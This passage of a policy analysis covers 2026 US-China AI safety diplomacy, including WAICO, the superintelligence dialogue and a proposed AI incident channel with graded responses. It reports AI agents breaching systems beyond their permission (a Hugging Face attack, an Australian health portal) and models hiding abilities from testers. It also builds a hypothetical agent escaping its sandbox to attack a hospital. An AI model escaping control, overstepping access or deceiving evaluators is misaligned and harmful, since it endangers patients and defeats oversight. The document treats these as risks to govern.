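In July 2025, CnAISDA convened the session at which Chinese companies adopted a revised version of their joint safety commitments. In April 2025, two months after the group's Paris launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that CnAISDA's ideas may be reaching the leadership. But the ideas could also have come from Zheng Nanning, who briefed the session, and Chinese officials use the same terms when discussing floods and epidemics.

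### Joint reports and the dialogue with Britain

Chinese experts have also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews what is known about AI risk. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the report, and Bengio chairs it. Zeng Yi sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition, Ya-Qin Zhang was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers.

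More than 100 experts contributed to the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the text. Chinese participation therefore doesn't show that Beijing agrees with the report. The experts' independence also makes the report more useful as common ground, because no government could remove a finding it disliked.

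The Singapore Consensus of May 2025, which Xue and Zhang helped to write along with Bengio and other Western scientists, divides the safety research that remains to be done into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after release. It also discusses where rivals could work together without giving away an advantage, as competing aircraft makers do when they share information about accidents. They could, for example, develop a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding its abilities, because a Chinese company gains nothing if an American model deceives its testers. Research on finding software flaws would be a poor choice, since the same methods help attackers.

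Zeng also co-led the World Internet Conference report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge. The report warned about risks to human survival. The CAC, which organises the conference, thereby gave a platform to a foreign academic who studies catastrophic risk.

Britain is also a promising partner at the official level. In May 2025 the British and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI. The British institute had approached Chinese organisations before, and it has the engineers to run a joint test if both governments want one. Singapore has gone further by working with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red teaming. An American laboratory would find that harder because the academy is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations.

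### China's multilateral line

Xi set out China's general position in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) highlights two of its principles: each country's sovereignty over how it uses AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the United Nations.

The Venice statement calls safety a public good, which benefits everyone if it prevents a catastrophe, whoever pays for it. The government's initiative instead applies the term to the technology itself, which it says poor countries should be able to use. A cheap open model for diagnosing malaria would be a public good in this second sense, but it would not make AI safer.

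In July 2025 China followed the initiative with the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which lists 13 areas for cooperation, including safety, computing infrastructure, data, energy use, standards and help for developing countries. On the same day Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). He warned of an AI "monopoly" and invited all willing governments to join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

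For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join Waico. Then, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. SESEC counted 37 members by early August: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population share looks too high, since India has not joined and the members have roughly 3.3 billion people, about 40% of the world total. No G7 or EU country has signed (The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*).

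WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. SESEC lists its three priorities as helping countries build AI capacity, matching those that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. The agreement also mentions reducing risks and promoting safe AI, but safety is not one of the listed priorities. The Council can set up working groups, so it could create one on loss of control without changing the treaty.

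WAICO is still being set up. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, on 6 November. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. He added that China would keep working to bring it into operation, with a focus on practical cooperation with the Global South. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, the Russian news site Vesti reports. The Russian business site Klerk reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so the agreement itself may not yet be in force.

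Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a "first summit" in Beijing, though the meeting may have been less formal than that name suggests. Iran's delegates asked for a department of AI ethics, affordable access to computing power and models, and action against military uses of AI.

China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, yet WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. Both positions suit China. Every country has a voice at the UN, and developing countries are in the majority there. China hosts WAICO and is by far its strongest member in AI, so it can move faster and has more influence over the result. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and does not seem to regard WAICO as a rival. Xinhua's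 *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling it a "natural development" of Xi's initiative.

Developing countries want what WAICO offers. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments of countries with few data centres have more reason to ask for training places than for rules on recursive self-improvement.

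In November 2026, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in the People's Daily that China would also welcome the United States as a member of Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which cites the South China Morning Post. China gave up nothing by offering, since the Trump administration was promoting its own group, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips and AI.

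### Shared ground or standing abroad?

Optimists think these forums build technical understanding that governments can use later. If they are right, the agreements should become more precise and begin to change what laboratories do. Chinese institutes would run the same tests as foreign ones and publish the results, including embarrassing ones. CnAISDA would gain staff and money, and the scientists would keep meeting even without a summit to draw attention to their work.

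Sceptics think the forums mainly improve China's reputation, especially among developing countries. If they are right, money and ministers would go to the bodies with the most members, and English texts would contain stronger commitments than Chinese ones. China would support verification in general but resist any inspection of its own laboratories. WAICO's members would also gradually adopt Chinese models and technical standards, a possibility that SESEC raises too.

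The optimists have the better account of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Between the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, participants replaced a rule that existing models could already break with a more workable one, which they would hardly have needed to do if the dialogues were a campaign for prestige. The red lines also overlap with Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, which fits the optimists' view, although the laboratory might have run those tests anyway.

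WAICO is closer to what the sceptics expect. China ratified the WAICO agreement in less than four months and sent its president to announce the organisation, while CnAISDA had no separate budget months after its launch. Even if China wants influence, WAICO would improve safety if some of the 5,000 training places Xi offered to developing countries were used to teach people how to test an agent before a ministry installs it.

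CnAISDA fits both accounts, because the people who run it and the government that allows it may want different things. Singer and colleagues consider the experts' concern genuine, but think the government backs the experts mainly to have a place in international discussions. This arrangement can last as long as the experts only talk. It would be harder to sustain if a foreign institute proposed to jointly test a leading Chinese model for self-replication and publish the results in both languages. The experts would have good reason to accept, but the government would risk an embarrassing result and gain little standing in Africa or Latin America.

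## Talks between the US and Chinese governments

The American and Chinese governments held one meeting on AI in 2024 and made one statement about nuclear weapons. In 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Neither government appears to have published rules for using that channel.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Officials from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California to hold the talks. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before the Biden administration left office.

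Biden and Xi achieved more in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to trust the other, because a country that keeps humans in control of this decision loses nothing if the other secretly does not. Both governments also included the commitment in their written accounts of the meeting, which makes it harder to deny later.

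### The Beijing summit and Claude Mythos

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Earlier that spring, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had shown strong hacking ability, which gave each government its own reason to talk. Chinese officials had to consider that an American company could now find flaws in their power stations' software, and American officials had to expect that a Chinese company would eventually release a similar model for anyone to download.

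Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the US and Chinese leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He described the countries as "two leading AI powers" that should develop and govern the technology together. The timing makes Mythos a likely cause of the talks, but the official announcement doesn't mention any model.

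In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) finds that the two governments described the summit as a whole quite differently, with Washington advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine. She calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Ambiguity is useful for starting a dialogue, but less so in an emergency, when both sides need to know what they agreed to.

In July Reuters reported that the two countries planned to discuss the risks of frontier models before Xi's visit to Washington in September. These would be the first AI talks under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after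 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai.

### The September agreement

Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Trump seemed less eager for change, writing before the meeting that super intelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents* contrasts Trump's statement with Xi's call at the White House for AI that is always under human control.

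The White House published the results late on 25 September. It said the two countries would hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China confirmed both points. Xinhua listed the AI agreement among eight outcomes of the visit, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*, but called the subject artificial intelligence rather than super intelligence.

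The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. Asked about this the next day, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American choice of term and wanted more discussion "to seek consensus" as the technology develops, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This response suggests that the leaders had not yet agreed on a name.

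The literal Chinese translation, 超级智能, normally keeps the stricter meaning of AI far beyond human ability. If a future agreement covered "incidents involving 超级智能", a Chinese lawyer could argue that it did not apply to any system that exists today.

Bessent named some possible subjects for the dialogue, including autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" on 28 September, but repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further on 23 October. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he wants the two countries to discuss "globally-applicable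 rules and standards" as well as risks. Bessent's list is much narrower, and Washington would have to deal with the dangers on it even if it had no interest in global rules.

### November 2026

Bessent described the dialogue in more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports him saying that the countries were still establishing the channel.

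Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and 超级智能 (superintelligence). The account keeps the two presidents' different terms, "AI" and "superintelligence". It includes a promise of an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but does not mention the incident channel, the dialogue or military AI.

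The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would forbid a ship's gun that automatically shoots down an incoming missile, but the second probably would not.

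VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm every strike. If it held, the Shenzhen understanding would cover far more than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing but which covered only nuclear weapons. Only the American side has described the Shenzhen understanding.

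That week, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work out sensible rules together, according to United Daily News' *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通* (2026). At the summit, however, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if he would accept a deal with Xi but not rules from an international body, in which case Wang's hope for global standards would have little chance.

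It is unclear from the public record whether the promised November exchange took place or, if it did, who attended and what they said. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported around 21 November that both sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th. It also said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had already chaired a first AI dialogue in the United States in September, but Yeni Şafak expected the first talks in November. The White House's phrase "next exchange" supports the United Daily News account. The September session may have been part of the economic talks.

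The same report places the preparations within the two countries' trade consultations. This helps because Bessent and He meet regularly and have their presidents' trust, but it also makes it easy for either side to cancel AI talks over a quarrel about soybeans or chips. The participants may also lack expertise. United Daily News names 15 officials who accompanied the presidents in Shenzhen, and none of them comes from the CAC or from the American centre that tests AI models. That is normal for a leaders' meeting, but the people who run an incident channel will need to know how to read an agent's activity records.

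### How an incident channel would work

Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the US government-funded broadcaster VOA that the US and Chinese governments would first each have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to do this work. Triolo also thinks the notification channel will last only if it protects sensitive information.

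The first requirement is not yet in place. China's guideline on emergency response to AI incidents is voluntary, and the country's planning agency has only promised to make disclosure of incidents mandatory. In the United States, the leading state laws would not have required even the Hugging Face intrusion to be reported. If a company does not report an escaped agent, the US government cannot warn China about it.

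Suppose an American company is testing an agent on cyberattacks, and the agent escapes its isolated environment at midnight. It breaks into a hospital in Hangzhou through a flaw in the hospital's scheduling software. By 2 a.m., doctors can no longer open patients' records.

Without a channel between the two governments, Chinese investigators who trace the attack to rented servers in Virginia have no way to tell whether it was an accident or an operation by American intelligence. If a second hospital fails an hour later, officials may conclude that an attack on the country has begun, and some will want to retaliate.

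With a working channel, the night could go like this:

1. **The company reports.** Its monitoring system notices the escape at 2.30 a.m. The company shuts down the agent and tells the responsible US agency which foreign addresses it contacted.
2. **The agency applies the threshold.** The agent has entered a system in China without permission and disrupted medical care. Either fact might be enough for a notification.
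3. **A duty officer calls Beijing.** She gives the time of the escape, the addresses of the servers and the signs by which technicians can recognise the agent. She also says what the company has already stopped and what it is still looking for.
4. **The Chinese side responds.** Technicians block the servers and search other hospitals for the same signs. They send back enough of the activity records, without patients' names, for the company to find any copy it has missed.
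5. **Both sides follow up.** Within a few days the US agency explains how the agent escaped, and the two governments correct anything they got wrong during the night.

The third step is the hardest because of the flaw in the scheduling software. Chinese hospitals need to know about the flaw to protect themselves, but American hospitals may use the same software, and telling a foreign government about an unrepaired flaw also gives it a way to attack them. The duty officer could first tell Beijing how to block the attack, and describe the flaw only once the software's maker has a repair ready. She can't work out such a sequence at three in the morning, so the two governments should agree on one in advance.

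The example also assumes that the company notices quickly. OpenAI says it recognised only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face of 11 to 13 July. A hotline cannot shorten such a delay, so the victim's government should also be able to use it to ask questions. Beijing could report an attack from servers in Virginia and ask whether an American company had lost control of an agent. Washington could then contact the owner of the servers, who may find the agent before its developer notices that it is missing.

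Now suppose an agent disrupts a hospital in Ohio, and it runs on an open-weight Chinese model that someone downloaded months ago. A call to Beijing would achieve less because the developer can't shut the agent down. The developer's engineers might still know how the model behaves and how to detect it. But the two governments would have to decide beforehand whether China has any duty to help when the operator is an unknown person in a third country.

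Experts disagree somewhat about what should trigger a call. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's rule, the duty officer could call Beijing before anyone notices harm, but would also have to call about many harmless intrusions. Chan's rule would avoid those calls, but the two sides might not talk until someone had been hurt. VOA mentions an intermediate case, in which Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. That is unauthorised access, but it may not have harmed any patient.

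Even a well-designed channel fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test calls about small incidents would help to build that habit and would show which telephone numbers no longer work.

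The two militaries have more practice at talks. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November, and that another group met in Shanghai later that month to reduce the risk of unsafe encounters. Yet a memorandum on preventing accidents progressed slowly because American officials disagreed about it. Similar disagreement could slow an AI channel.

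### Liu Chong's graded responses

Liu Chong of the state security think tank CICIR has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on graded responses instead of fixed red lines. Shared terms would help because a broad definition of loss of control, like the one in the Tsinghua glossary, can mislead negotiators.

Grades could be useful because a fixed red line discourages honesty. If the two countries declared that no AI may ever attack a hospital abroad, a government that reported such an attack would be admitting a grave violation. It might prefer to say nothing and hope that investigators never trace the agent. A graded scheme would make a small admission cheap. The following grades are only an illustration of how one might look:

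| Grade | What an agent has done | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probed a foreign website without getting in | The company corrects the fault, and its government counts the case in a yearly summary |
| 2 | Entered a foreign company's network without doing damage | Written notice within three days |
| 3 | Disrupted a hospital or power station | A call within an hour and help with the repair |
| 4 | Reached systems that control nuclear weapons | The two leaders speak at once |

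The fourth grade follows a suggestion by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who told VOA that news of an incident in nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. She also distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. This distinction is hard to apply in the first hours, when nobody knows which has happened. The grades in the table depend on the damage instead, so officials could use them before they know the cause.

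Under a graded scheme, a government can place an embarrassing incident one grade too low, and officials may treat anything below the top grade as acceptable. The scheme also applies only after something has gone wrong, whereas the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing are meant to stop developers from building certain systems at all. A country could use both approaches, forbidding its own companies to let models copy themselves without permission and using grades when it reports a breach to the other country.

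### What experts expect

American specialists expect little from the talks in the near future. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the present relationship allows. In his view, China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He still sees value in a dialogue that helps both governments understand the risks.

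Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's CSET calls a conversation about risks "the low-hanging fruit". Each country would explain how it sees the dangers and what it can do about them within its own system. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later ones. These goals are modest, but it is not known whether the two governments have met them, because neither seems to have described an exchange about incidents or tests.

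Fudan University (2026) published a commentary ten days after the Beijing summit that calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and welcomes a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. DigiChina's specialist commentary *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* is less hopeful and describes the promise of the same new channels as uncertain.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, shares the Chinese optimism. In a July 2026 memo, it read the signals from China as promising. It has a motive to find such signals, because the agreement it wants needs China's consent. Some later evidence supports this reading, since China confirmed the dialogue in September and Xi brought up human control again in Shenzhen. But the institute hopes for limits on development, and neither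 government has offered any.

### Chip controls and the American lead

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* on the aggregator HeadTopics. It took effect on the day the presidents met. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

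Bessent told CNBC that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. If Washington believes this, it will not sign an agreement that lets China catch up. China, in turn, has reason to oppose a general halt, which would preserve its disadvantage.

A fair limit on computing power is hard to set because no single number would affect both countries equally. Suppose the largest American model takes 10²⁷ calculations to train and the largest Chinese one 10²⁶. If both countries freeze their models at the present size, the United States keeps a tenfold lead. If both accept a limit of 10²⁶, only American companies have to shrink their models. Chip controls make the gap more bitter for China because it did not choose to be behind.

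The American lead therefore blocks agreements that would slow development, cap computing power or share technology that makes models more capable. It doesn't stop the two governments from warning each other about an escaped agent or discussing how to detect a model that hides its abilities, because neither would change which country is ahead.

Recent events support this distinction. The chip rule did not stop the summit, and Xi still asked for coordination on AI safety. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who thinks Beijing wants to preserve its relationship with Trump because other officials are driving the restrictions. This basis for cooperation is fragile. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China has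 also suspended talks to punish Washington before, breaking off several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

Trading chips for safety promises also looks unpromising, because Chinese companies hardly want the chips that the US allows them to buy. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip available to them under licence, but Bessent says they have ordered few of them while China builds its own supply.

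### Verification

Neither government can see what the other does inside its laboratories or command centres. For example, neither has explained how anyone would monitor their understanding on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An inspector could watch an officer press a button to fire a weapon in an exercise, but the army could change the software the next day so that the weapon fires without the button being pressed.

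Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to act faster than their opponents. He thinks commanders will come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. A clear definition would be useful even without inspections, because each army could train its officers to follow it.

Without verification, the two governments cannot rely on any promise that would give a large and lasting advantage to whoever broke it. A secret training run that breaks a limit on computing power, for example, could decide who leads in AI for years. Verification matters much less for an incident channel, because events provide some evidence of whether a report is true. If Washington reports that it has shut down an agent and the attack on the Hangzhou hospital stops two minutes later, Beijing has some reason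 to believe the report. The attack could still have been deliberate and the report a cover story, but the hospital would be working again either way.

The two countries could also begin with measures that each can verify alone. American testers can already examine Chinese open-weight models without Beijing's permission. Chinese testers have less access to the leading American models, whose weights are closed. If the governments exchanged testing methods, as Bessent proposed, each could try the other's methods on its own models to see whether they work.

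### Secrecy

Verification would be easier if the two governments shared more information, but each has good reasons not to. A test of whether a model can hack into a power station can also serve as instructions for doing so. A detailed report on an intrusion may reveal how a country monitors its networks. Companies also fear that a foreign government would pass their training methods to competitors.

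This makes joint testing of the most dangerous cyber abilities very unlikely. It also limits how fully either side can explain an incident that touched a military or intelligence network. But the first message through an incident channel can be short. The duty officer in the example needed only times, addresses and advice on how to stop the agent, not the model's weights or training data. Safety procedures are even easier to share. If an American company found that a certain network setup let agents escape, it could warn Chinese companies not to use it without telling them how to build a better model.

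Secrecy inside each country may be the larger problem. Intelligence agencies that use a security flaw could ask their governments to keep quiet about it, even after an AI agent has exploited it. A domestic reporting law would bring such conflicts to the government's attention early but could not resolve them.

### Mistrust of motives

Each government suspects that the other wants safety talks for reasons other than safety. The commentators quoted by Asia Times saw the American proposal as a sign of fear and expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway, which it did in November. On the same day, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI supply chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries. She objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" (封闭排他的小圈子), according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). American officials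 suspect that Beijing's calls for global rules are a way to hold back the leading companies, which are American.

Neither government trusts the other enough to accept an agreement in which it has to act first. If the US asked China to keep its best open-weight models private for six months and offered to relax chip controls afterwards, China would expect the controls to stay in place. Joint rules for third countries would fail for a similar reason, because each government would look for clauses that favour the other's companies.

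It could also weaken the incident channel when it is most needed. A telephone call will not reassure an official in Beijing who believes that the Americans invent accidents to hide attacks. The best remedy is a record of earlier calls that proved accurate. If Washington has reported five minor incidents in a year and Chinese technicians have confirmed the details each time, the sixth report will be easier to believe.

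Other measures need almost no trust between the two countries. A country that makes its companies report escaped agents protects its own hospitals first, whatever the other country does. Holding the conversation Bresnick suggests about what each side can do at home and agreeing on a list of telephone numbers would both be easy ways to start. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
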